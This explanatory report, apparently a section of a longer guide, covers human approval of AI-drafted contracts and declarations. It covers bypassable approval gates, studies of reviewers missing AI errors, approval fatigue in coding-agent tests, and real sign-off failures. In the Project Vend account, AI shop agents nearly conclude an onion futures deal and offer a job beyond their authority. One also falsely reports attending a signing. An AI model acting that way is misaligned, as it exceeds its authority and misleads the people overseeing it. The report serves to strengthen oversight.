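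The simulated conversation included no working approval control, so it shows only what the agent said it would do. If the sign-off policy were just an instruction in the agent's prompt, the agent could defeat it by saying "No". A technical block would work without the agent's consent, as long as the IT department refused to build the bypass. An AI system should therefore have no say in which documents count as urgent exceptions.

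### How can a company test the block?

Jarmak built an approval queue to hold decisions that an AI agent wasn't allowed to make. An audit found that actions could bypass the queue because some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, and some commands could run without the check the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could report that an approval existed while letting an action go ahead without the person who was supposed to approve it.

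A second control failed in a similar way. It was supposed to stop an agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped enforcing that rule when one program was missing from the computer, which engineers call failing open. Jarmak found both problems in systems meant to be cautious, but two cases from one author don't show how common such failures are.

The monograph recommends testing an approval gate by trying to break it in a contained environment. For the pump maker, that means a copy of the signing service with an invented supplier, because a failed test on the real one could send a real contract. The tests might be:

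| Test | The block works if |
|---|---|
| Reject the contract, then try to sign it | The service refuses |
| Approve it, then change the liability cap | The service requires a new approval |
| Disconnect the registry | The service refuses and alerts someone |
| Use the same permission twice | The second attempt fails |
| Use a permission from last week | The attempt fails |
| Try an administrator's account or the signing company's website | The attempt fails there too |

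The last test is the easiest to forget because people who design a block usually test only the route they designed. The company should rerun all six tests whenever it changes the software or anyone's access rights.

Jarmak also uses four conditions for effective human oversight from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the relevant evidence, be free to decide without compulsion, and intend to do the job. A hard block meets the first condition, and showing the director the exact text helps with the second. Neither gives them enough time to read the contract or a reason to take the task seriously.

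No one has tested the framework empirically, and Jarmak rates none of the monograph's evidence on human approval gates as strong. This matters less for the six tests above than for claims about people, because the pump maker can check whether its service blocks a rejected contract, but not whether the directors who approve contracts are paying attention.

### What can't a hard block do?

A hard block can't stop people from approving a document with the wrong content. If both directors overlook the €5,000,000 cap and approve the file, every check passes and the company signs. The same happens if the head of quality approves a declaration based on a test of the old motor. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't stop an authorised person from being deceived, approvers from colluding, or a trusted source from supplying wrong data.

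A company might try to solve this by also requiring a minimum AI quality score. One of Jarmak's systems does something similar for code changes, with a threshold of 850 out of 1,000. One change scored 950 on its sixth review. The threshold can block low-scoring changes, but the score may not measure what people care about. A well-written contract could score highly even with the wrong cap.

A block also can't stop someone from copying the text into an email. The purchasing manager could paste the motor contract into a message, write "We accept these terms" and send it from her own account. The signing service would have no record of it, but the supplier might still be able to hold the company to the deal. Software that scans outgoing mail would catch some of these messages, but not a photograph of the screen sent from her phone.

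The company is better protected if it agrees with the supplier, before negotiations start, that neither is bound until both have signed through a named service.

Such an agreement isn't practical for a declaration of conformity, because the company doesn't know everyone who may rely on it. A salesperson could send an unsigned draft to a customer who then installs the pump. Marking every page "Draft, not approved" would help, but the marking could be lost if someone retyped the text. The company could also publish its signed declarations at one web address and tell customers to check there before relying on a copy.

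## Do people catch the errors in AI drafts before they sign?

The invented pump maker's signing service can hold the motor contract until two directors approve it, but the directors still have to notice if the liability cap is wrong. Experiments with other kinds of reviewers suggest they may miss such an error. Physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts in one simulation, and testers approved most of the dangerous commands in another. However, law students checked court papers faster and more accurately with an AI tool's help, so whether reviewers catch errors depends a lot on what they see and have to do.

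### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The closest experiment to approving an AI-drafted document comes from American primary care. Patients send questions through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer them. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. It was a simulation, so nothing went to a real patient. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts:

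- a typo in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot; and
- a reply about a stomach bug to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

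These figures imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and still left its error in place. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has found the errors that matter.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, users of a more accurate drafting tool might miss a larger share of its errors.

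The study had only 20 physicians and four errors, so the exact miss rate is uncertain. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own.

### How much of this carries over to contracts?

A director who approves the motor contract is in much the same position as the physicians. She has the expertise and the authority, the text is fluent and mostly right, and one click sends it out in her name. The ketoacidosis draft most resembles a false declaration of conformity, because it read well and the evidence against it was in another document, the parent's message.

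The two-thirds figure itself doesn't apply to the motor contract. A lawyer, a finance director and the supplier also read the contract, and the directors can take days over it. But a contract is much longer than a reply to a patient, so an error is easier to miss.

Physicians are also choosier in real use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live trials and a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending them.

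This is reassuring about physicians, but less so about directors. A physician who dislikes a draft can ignore it and type three sentences of her own, but a director can't write her own motor contract on Friday afternoon. She can only approve the draft, refuse it or ask for changes, so the simulation may resemble her situation more closely than live messaging does.

### Is editing a draft less work than writing one?

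Companies adopt drafting tools to save time, but careful review uses up some of the time saved. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI replies to patients with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. A separate AI model estimated how much of each draft a clinician would delete and how much she would add. By that estimate, the best drafting models would reduce her edits by only 25% to 26%.

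In drafts by one of those models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about 20% of the content matched the clinicians' replies, and the drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written. But the rest of the content wasn't necessarily wrong. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced the editing by just 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and the figures are a poor measure of how many drafts contain errors.

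The hospital didn't use the drafts with patients. Dartmouth's own account of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, says that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one, but it leaves measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would offer a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it.

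Contracts differ because companies rarely write them from scratch. Without an AI draft, the pump maker would start from last year's template, which also needs checking. Still, if the company budgets five minutes for a review that takes an hour, the reviewer will have to skip most of it. The company should time a few careful reviews before deciding how many documents one person can approve.

### AI help for reviewing debt cases

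AI can also help reviewers check a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can give a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

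The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. Rushed reviewers evidently miss many errors even when AI isn't involved.

The researchers then trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, using the same checklist. One group worked without AI, while the other saw an AI tool's answer for each requirement, with quotations from the file and links to the pages they came from.

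The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and 25.9% faster. The gains in accuracy were largest where the answer was buried in the file:

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 78% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% |
| Request doesn't exceed the original claim | 90% | 91% |

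Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound cases. The assisted students caught 17 of 18 inflated requests, compared with 11 for the unassisted students. But they caught nine of the 11 defects that should have ended the case, only one more than the unassisted students. They caught most of the AI tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong answers on points that unassisted students got right.

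The participants were students working for a few hours, and longer use could make them trust the tool too much or too little. The website also marked any requirement as satisfied if the student ran out of time, which may have lowered the slower group's accuracy. The court and the researchers are planning a year-long study.

The bigger difference from signing AI drafts is that the students were using AI to check papers that debt buyers had filed. At the pump maker, the equivalent would be a separate checking tool that shows the engineer where each statement in a declaration appears in the test report.

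Worledge and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments on legal work. In one, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, and the quality changed little or not at all. Another tested AI summaries and highlighting on 206 law students. The third involved only four practising lawyers and didn't measure changes in accuracy. The descriptions don't include a count of the errors lawyers caught in AI drafts.

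*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, argues that research on legal AI has not measured how easy the AI's errors are to detect. Similar evidence on engineers who certify products is also hard to find, so the pump maker has to reason from other professions.

### Errors that aren't in the text

Williams distinguishes errors of commission in an AI draft, such as an invented court decision, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a decision the court has to follow. A reviewer can check an error of commission against a record because it is in the text. With an error of omission, no sentence in the draft is wrong, so a reviewer can read every line carefully and find nothing to correct.

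The declaration contains an error of commission if it gives the pump's pressure rating as 16 bar when the test report gives 10, and an error of omission if it leaves out a law that applies to the pump. The change of motor is even harder to catch, because the declaration can still match the test report.

People can miss errors that are visible on the screen. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the misspelled medicine. Only five flagged the missing warning about ketoacidosis.

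Language models may be especially likely to leave out questions they should ask. In the Dartmouth data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special prompts or training did so in only 2%. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet. A physician replaced that suggestion with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

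Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. That seems right for a question nobody has thought of, but it seems too pessimistic for things a company can list in advance. If the pump maker's checklist requires a late-delivery clause, a lawyer can see that the clause is missing without drafting the contract again. The Los Angeles students all had such a checklist, and even those without AI rejected more defective cases than the court had. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist and the extra time may have contributed to this result.

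### Why do people accept wrong output?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses the term for two kinds of human error. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error is following the system's advice despite evidence against it. Both are errors in reviewing, whereas Williams uses the same words for errors in the draft.

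Green examined 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Any token human involvement can satisfy the rule |
| Stress that a person has discretion | 14 | People often override the machine when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
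| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and the suggested ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

In the research behind these objections, people trusted algorithms too much in some settings and too little in others. London police judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and kept them in jail. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, which is some evidence against the objections.

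Most of this evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A director can check a contract's liability cap against the agreed offer. Green's pessimism therefore applies less to copied facts like the cap than to judgement calls, such as whether the new motor requires another pressure test.

Green warns that oversight rules can create a false sense of security and shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the people operating it. Green would instead require government agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval. The pump maker could similarly test its reviewers on old contracts with known errors before relying on their reviews.

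*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. For example, an engineer who opens a drafted declaration that cites three laws may check those three without considering whether a fourth applies.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising AI gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires. An engineer who has spent five years only approving declarations may no longer know how to prepare one. One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. Their position paper describes the evidence specific to AI agents as emerging, so its claim about long-term skill loss is less certain than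 the claim that people miss errors today.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue was a risk long before generative AI, as when bank employees signed foreclosure affidavits in bulk. But AI agents can produce approval requests much faster.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show fatigue. A better test involved 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the test replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

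Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it benefits if human review looks weak. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a director does. The study is still much larger than the one with 20 physicians, and both found that most reviewers missed the problem.

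Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with a stream of small ones. It doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds about what they want.

### What does a second reviewer add?

Suppose the pump maker's tool drafts 1,000 documents and 50 of them (5%) contain an error. If a reviewer misses two thirds of the errors, as the physicians did, and corrects the rest, the company signs about 33 documents that still contain an error, or 3.3% of the total. The 5% is invented and the two thirds comes from medicine, so the result is only an illustration.

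A second reviewer who is equally careful and fully independent would also miss two thirds of those 33, leaving 22 (2.2%). Independence here means that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to find than any other.

That is unlikely in practice, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy, and each reviewer misses a third of them. The other 25 can be found only by opening a test report, which neither reviewer does. The first reviewer still misses 33 errors, but the second now reduces that only to 28. Adding more reviewers who don't open the report couldn't bring the number below 25.

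| Second reviewer | Faulty documents signed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Equally careful and fully independent | 22 |
| Equally careful, but misses the same hard errors | 28 |
| Trusts the first and approves everything | 33 |

The company may sign more than the 33 faulty documents in the last row if each reviewer checks less carefully because they rely on the other's check.

The second reviewer is more useful if she checks something different from the first. At the pump maker, a lawyer could read the motor contract while the production planner compares its quantities and delivery dates with the factory's needs. Reducing errors in the drafts may help more than adding a second reviewer. If the company halves the tool's error rate to 2.5%, for example by copying prices and dates from trusted records, a single reviewer would miss about 17 faulty documents. Two independent reviewers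 would miss more than that at the old rate.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Judging before seeing the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, and Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document evaluation tool that requires a reviewer to finish her own assessment before it shows her the AI's beside it. Zhang, Lu and Zhu demonstrate the tool on one research paper but don't test whether it improves anyone's judgement.

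Before opening a contract, a director can write down the price, term and liability cap she expects, and software can then highlight where the draft differs. An engineer could do the same with the laws and tests she expects a declaration to cite. This takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

Links to sources have the strongest evidence, because the Los Angeles tool used them and its users became faster and more accurate. But the study compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show how much the links contributed. In the earlier experiment with 206 law students, highlighting the relevant passages in a legal complaint cut the time taken by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A company choosing between highlighting and summaries should probably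 choose highlighting.

Links can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Each link should therefore open the exact line in the test report, and the engineer has to read that line.

Planting errors in drafts tests whether reviewers are paying attention, and Phoenix police are trying this with Draft One. There is less evidence that it improves attention. A reviewer who misses two thirds of errors would still catch at least one of three planted ones about 70% of the time, so the pump maker would need to plant many more than three. The errors would have to be as subtle as real mistakes, and the company would need a hard block to stop it from signing a contract with a planted error still in it. It should also tell staff how it will use the results, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring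 is workplace surveillance.

Rotation and breaks might prevent some of the decline that Anthropic's testers showed over a session. But their benefit is probably limited, because even fresh testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Rotation can also replace a reviewer who knows the deal. A director who has followed the motor deal for a month may notice a wrong cap that a rested colleague would accept.

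The evidence for asking for fewer approvals is only indirect. It comes from the decline over long sessions and the closer attention people give to plans. Fewer approvals do leave more time for the documents that matter most, if the company's risk tiers are sound. If the pump maker stopped requiring approval for its 400 small purchase orders a week, which take one minute each, reviewers could spend another 23 minutes on each of the remaining 15 contracts and two declarations. The company could then plant errors to find out whether the extra time helps.

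## How has sign-off failed in practice?

The five cases below show four ways sign-off can fail. The signatory may not exist, may have no way of knowing whether the document is true, or may not read it, or the organisation may never ask anyone to approve it. Two of the cases, forged certificates for aircraft engine parts and mass-produced foreclosure affidavits, did not involve AI, but they are included because an AI tool can produce the same kinds of paperwork faster.

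### Engine parts with forged certificates

Between January 2019 and July 2023, the British parts trader AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged release certificates, the same kind of document as EASA Form 1. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted the case, says in its press release *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* that the company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also wrote false shipping memos to suggest that the parts came from manufacturers such as Safran, and he invented sales and quality managers to sign emails and documents.

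A real inspector may have signed the original certificate, but nobody with authority had signed the altered one. The buyers' inspectors should have checked this when the parts arrived. Reading the certificate more carefully would have told them little, because it started out as a genuine one. They had to ask the organisation named on it:

1. Find the issuer's contact details independently, for example from an aviation authority's list of approved organisations. The seller may have put a false phone number on the certificate.
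2. Send the issuer a copy, including the tracking number.
3. Ask it to compare the part number, serial or batch number, quantity and date with its own record. A forger may have kept the genuine tracking number and changed everything else.
4. Ask who bought the parts, because a forger could also attach an unaltered copy of a genuine certificate to different parts.
5. Keep the parts off aircraft until the issuer answers.

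In 2023 an airline contacted Safran about a part from AOG, and Safran found that its certificate was fake. Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at TAP, the Portuguese airline. Aviation authorities in Britain, the United States and the EU then issued alerts about every part AOG had supplied.

Buyers might have caught AOG's fraud by checking a few certificates. The Serious Fraud Office says that 90% of AOG's revenue came from fraud. If the same share of its certificates was forged, a buyer who checked two at random would have had a 99% chance of finding a forgery. Spot checks are much less likely to catch a seller who forges one certificate in a hundred.

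AOG charged £6.9 million for the parts, but airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, and airlines around the world had to ground planes. According to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026), the falsified records made the parts unairworthy, so airlines couldn't keep using them even if they looked sound. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison in February 2026.

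The hypothetical pump maker could use the same check if its motor supplier sends a test certificate from an outside laboratory. Someone should look up the laboratory through its accrediting body, then ask the laboratory whether it issued that certificate for that motor.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In many US states, a lender must go to court before taking a borrower's home. It can often prove its case with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears from personal knowledge to how much the borrower owes and who owns the loan.

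Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which left him about a minute for each in a working month of roughly 170 hours. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer defending a woman in Maine against foreclosure, questioned him under oath. Stephan admitted that he didn't check whether the exhibits were attached. He also didn't sign in front of a notary, although a notary certified each time that he had. The press soon called the practice "robo-signing".

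Stephan had his employer's authority to sign, and his signature was genuine. His failure is best described as signing statements he could not know were true. He didn't read the affidavits properly, but reading them would not have been enough, because a statement that a borrower owes $72,000 looks the same if she owes $62,000. To check the affidavits, he needed the borrower's payment history and the loan's ownership records, which he had no time to open.

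Checking the affidavits properly would have been expensive. If each took 20 minutes, 10,000 of them would have required about 20 people working full time for a month.

GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders halted foreclosures within weeks. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of that was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. The settlement also covered other misconduct, so only part of the sum was for bad signatures.

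The lenders argued that nearly all these borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. That may be true, but a court reads the affidavit partly to identify any borrower who hasn't, and it can't do that with an affidavit nobody checked.

The same scandal also produced false signatures. At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, workers signed the name of a colleague, Linda Green, on documents she never saw. DocX's founder received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. Because Linda Green was a real employee, checking that she existed and had authority would not have exposed the false signatures.

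The pump maker's head of quality could become a robo-signer without anyone intending it. The company's drafting tool could prepare 300 declarations for a new product range in a morning, and a sales deadline could mean they all have to be signed by Friday.

### Court papers that cite invented cases

Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules requires a lawyer who signs a court filing to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026). The lawyer is responsible for the contents whichever tool wrote the draft. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that at least one state has gone further, amending its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate.

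The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers suing an airline cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned them in 2023, mainly because they kept vouching for the decisions after the court had questioned them.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By mid-2026 it had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Some of the growth may reflect better reporting, because the database relies on contributions from the public. It also includes cases in which people represented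 themselves, and it can't include fabrications that no court noticed.

A New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable*, led to one of the harshest penalties of 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of the defence lawyer's briefs didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, he blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms", according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*. His reply also contained a false citation, as did the next brief he tried to file.

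In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client because of the lawyer's filings. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She said she did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing, only to their filing the results unchecked.

Most penalties are smaller. In a Louisiana case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's review had worked, but it didn't cover the version the lawyer filed.

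A signatory's claim to have checked a document may also be unreliable. Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that a New York lawyer who had signed two briefs with fabricated citations told the court that she typically checks each citation by hand against a legal database. The judge found that she obviously had not done so here, since a manual check would have exposed every fake immediately, and fined her $2,500.

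Specialised legal research tools hallucinate, as general-purpose chatbots do. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research systems that look up real sources before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer can't assume a case is real because a specialised tool cited it.

Restrepo and colleagues have a theory about why the fabrications are easy to miss. In their mathematical model, an AI tool can produce a run of correct legal analysis and then suddenly start fabricating, so a lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs will become less careful just before the fabrication begins. The model drastically simplifies real systems and is weak evidence that commercial tools behave this way. Their advice to check every citation is sound even if the model is wrong.

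### The references in Deloitte's report

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July. The report cited books and an article that don't exist, and attributed a quotation to a court order that doesn't contain it.

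Deloitte's partner in charge was the closest to a signatory, and the firm should have compared each reference with its source. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also had a chance to check the report. Three days before the report's date, a department official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, mostly broken links in the footnotes. Checking links can't reveal an invented book, because a book citation usually has no link.

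The errors entered at the very end of the work. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its team had used AI tools for two publishing tasks: shortening a court case summary, and completing and formatting citations to match a style guide. The team gave the tool its source list and draft citations. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

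The employment department afterwards checked the references line by line. Beside one of the nonexistent books, its table lists Deloitte's reference as a different work, which the supposed author wrote with two colleagues. The tool therefore appears to have turned a real source into a false one while formatting the citation. Software that marked every difference between the citations before and after formatting would have shown the changed title.

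Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). A newspaper sent questions to the employment department on 22 August and asked about the court order five days later. The report had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of the order, which do not exist, and had misspelled the judge's name.

Accounts of the failed review contradict each other. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm told the finance department that it had informed its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause. The client had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer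 code. It demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11.

Deloitte paid back more than A$97,000, the department told CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract price. The partner responsible is leaving the firm, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. By December 2025 the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The corrected report also needed correcting and was replaced again in February 2026, according to the page that hosts it, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

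Deloitte says the corrections don't affect its findings. It may be right, since most of the work concerned computer code and official records. But the government was paying for independent assurance, and readers can't check a claim when its footnote cites a book that doesn't exist.

### A contract for onions

In the Deloitte and court cases, somebody was supposed to check the document. *Project Vend* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes AI agents that nearly made a contract that nobody was assigned to check. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had set up a version of the Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, to run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the second phase, they added another AI agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive.

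An engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and the two sides would settle any difference from the market price in cash. Anthropic says both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. The chief executive agent then cancelled the plan.

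The employee may have been wrong about the law, because the Act prohibits onion contracts made on an exchange or under its rules, and this was a private deal in a company chat. Other rules on financial bets might still have applied. Either way, a shop agent should not have been trading in onion prices, and the deal was stopped only because an employee happened to see it.

In the experiment, Claudius did have to go through a person before buying anything, because it had no access to a payment system. That control limits an agent's spending but doesn't stop it from making promises. Air Canada lost its chatbot case over a statement about a discount.

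The AI chief executive was a poor substitute for a human approver. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than 100. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no authority to employ people, it answered that the chief executive would have to approve the offer anyway.

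During the first phase, in early 2025, Anthropic found that Claudius had told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Claudius also claimed to have attended a contract signing at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. An AI agent's own report that someone signed or approved a document is therefore no evidence that they did, so the record has to come from the signing system.

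The onion contract cost nothing. The customers were Anthropic staff, many of whom were trying to trick the agents, and the experiment used 2025 models. Newer models might well refuse such a contract, but the pump maker shouldn't rely on that if it gives its tool a mailbox.

In the five cases, no AI tool concluded a binding contract or issued a certificate without authority. The closest case is the onion contract, which was only proposed.

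### Which controls would have helped?

| Case | What failed | Would probably have helped | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft parts | No real signatory | Asking the named issuer | Reading the certificate more carefully |
| Foreclosures | The signatory could not know | Access to loan records, and a cap on documents per day | A signatory registry |
| Court filings | The signatory did not read | Looking up every cited case in the final version | More rounds of AI review |
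| Deloitte | Reviewers did not check the sources | Opening each source after the last formatting step | Testing the links |
| Onion contract | No approval step | A hard block on accepting contracts | A second agent using the same model |

The categories overlap. Stephan didn't read his affidavits properly either, and Deloitte's reviewers read the citations without looking up the sources. Identifying which failure came first still matters, because a company that treats every case as carelessness will respond with more training. Deloitte had already trained its team to check AI output against source materials, and that didn't prevent the failure.

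Checking the signer's identity and authority would have made no difference to most of these documents. Stephan, the lawyers and Deloitte's partner were who they claimed to be and had authority to act. Digital signatures could have exposed AOG's certificates, because Zamora couldn't have produced Safran's, but only if buyers had refused certificates without one.

A hard block would have stopped the onion contract. It would have done much less in the court cases if it required only the lawyer's approval, since each lawyer was willing to file. A better condition is a record that somebody opened every cited case, although a determined lawyer could open them all without reading them.

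Adding a signatory isn't a dependable remedy either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a brief with AI-generated citations in a Delaware federal court. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. If the pump maker sends its second director the motor contract ten minutes before the offer expires, her signature will add little protection because she will have little time to check the contract.

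Some of the missing checks would have taken only hours. Deloitte's report had at least 138 footnotes. At five minutes each, someone could have looked them all up in under 12 hours, or a little longer where a footnote cited several works. Checking that the 60 cases in the *Flycatcher* brief existed would have taken perhaps three hours. But no quick check would have given one man personal knowledge of 10,000 loans a month, so GMAC needed either more people to sign its foreclosure affidavits or fewer affidavits.

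In each case, someone outside the approval process exposed the problem: a borrower's lawyer, an airline's engineer, an academic, a judge, or a colleague reading the chat. This is partly because nobody writes about an invented citation that a reviewer catches before filing. These five failures therefore can't show how often sign-off works.

The pattern should still worry a company that issues declarations of conformity, because no opposing lawyer or academic reader checks those declarations for mistakes. A false declaration could stay in use until the pump it covers fails.
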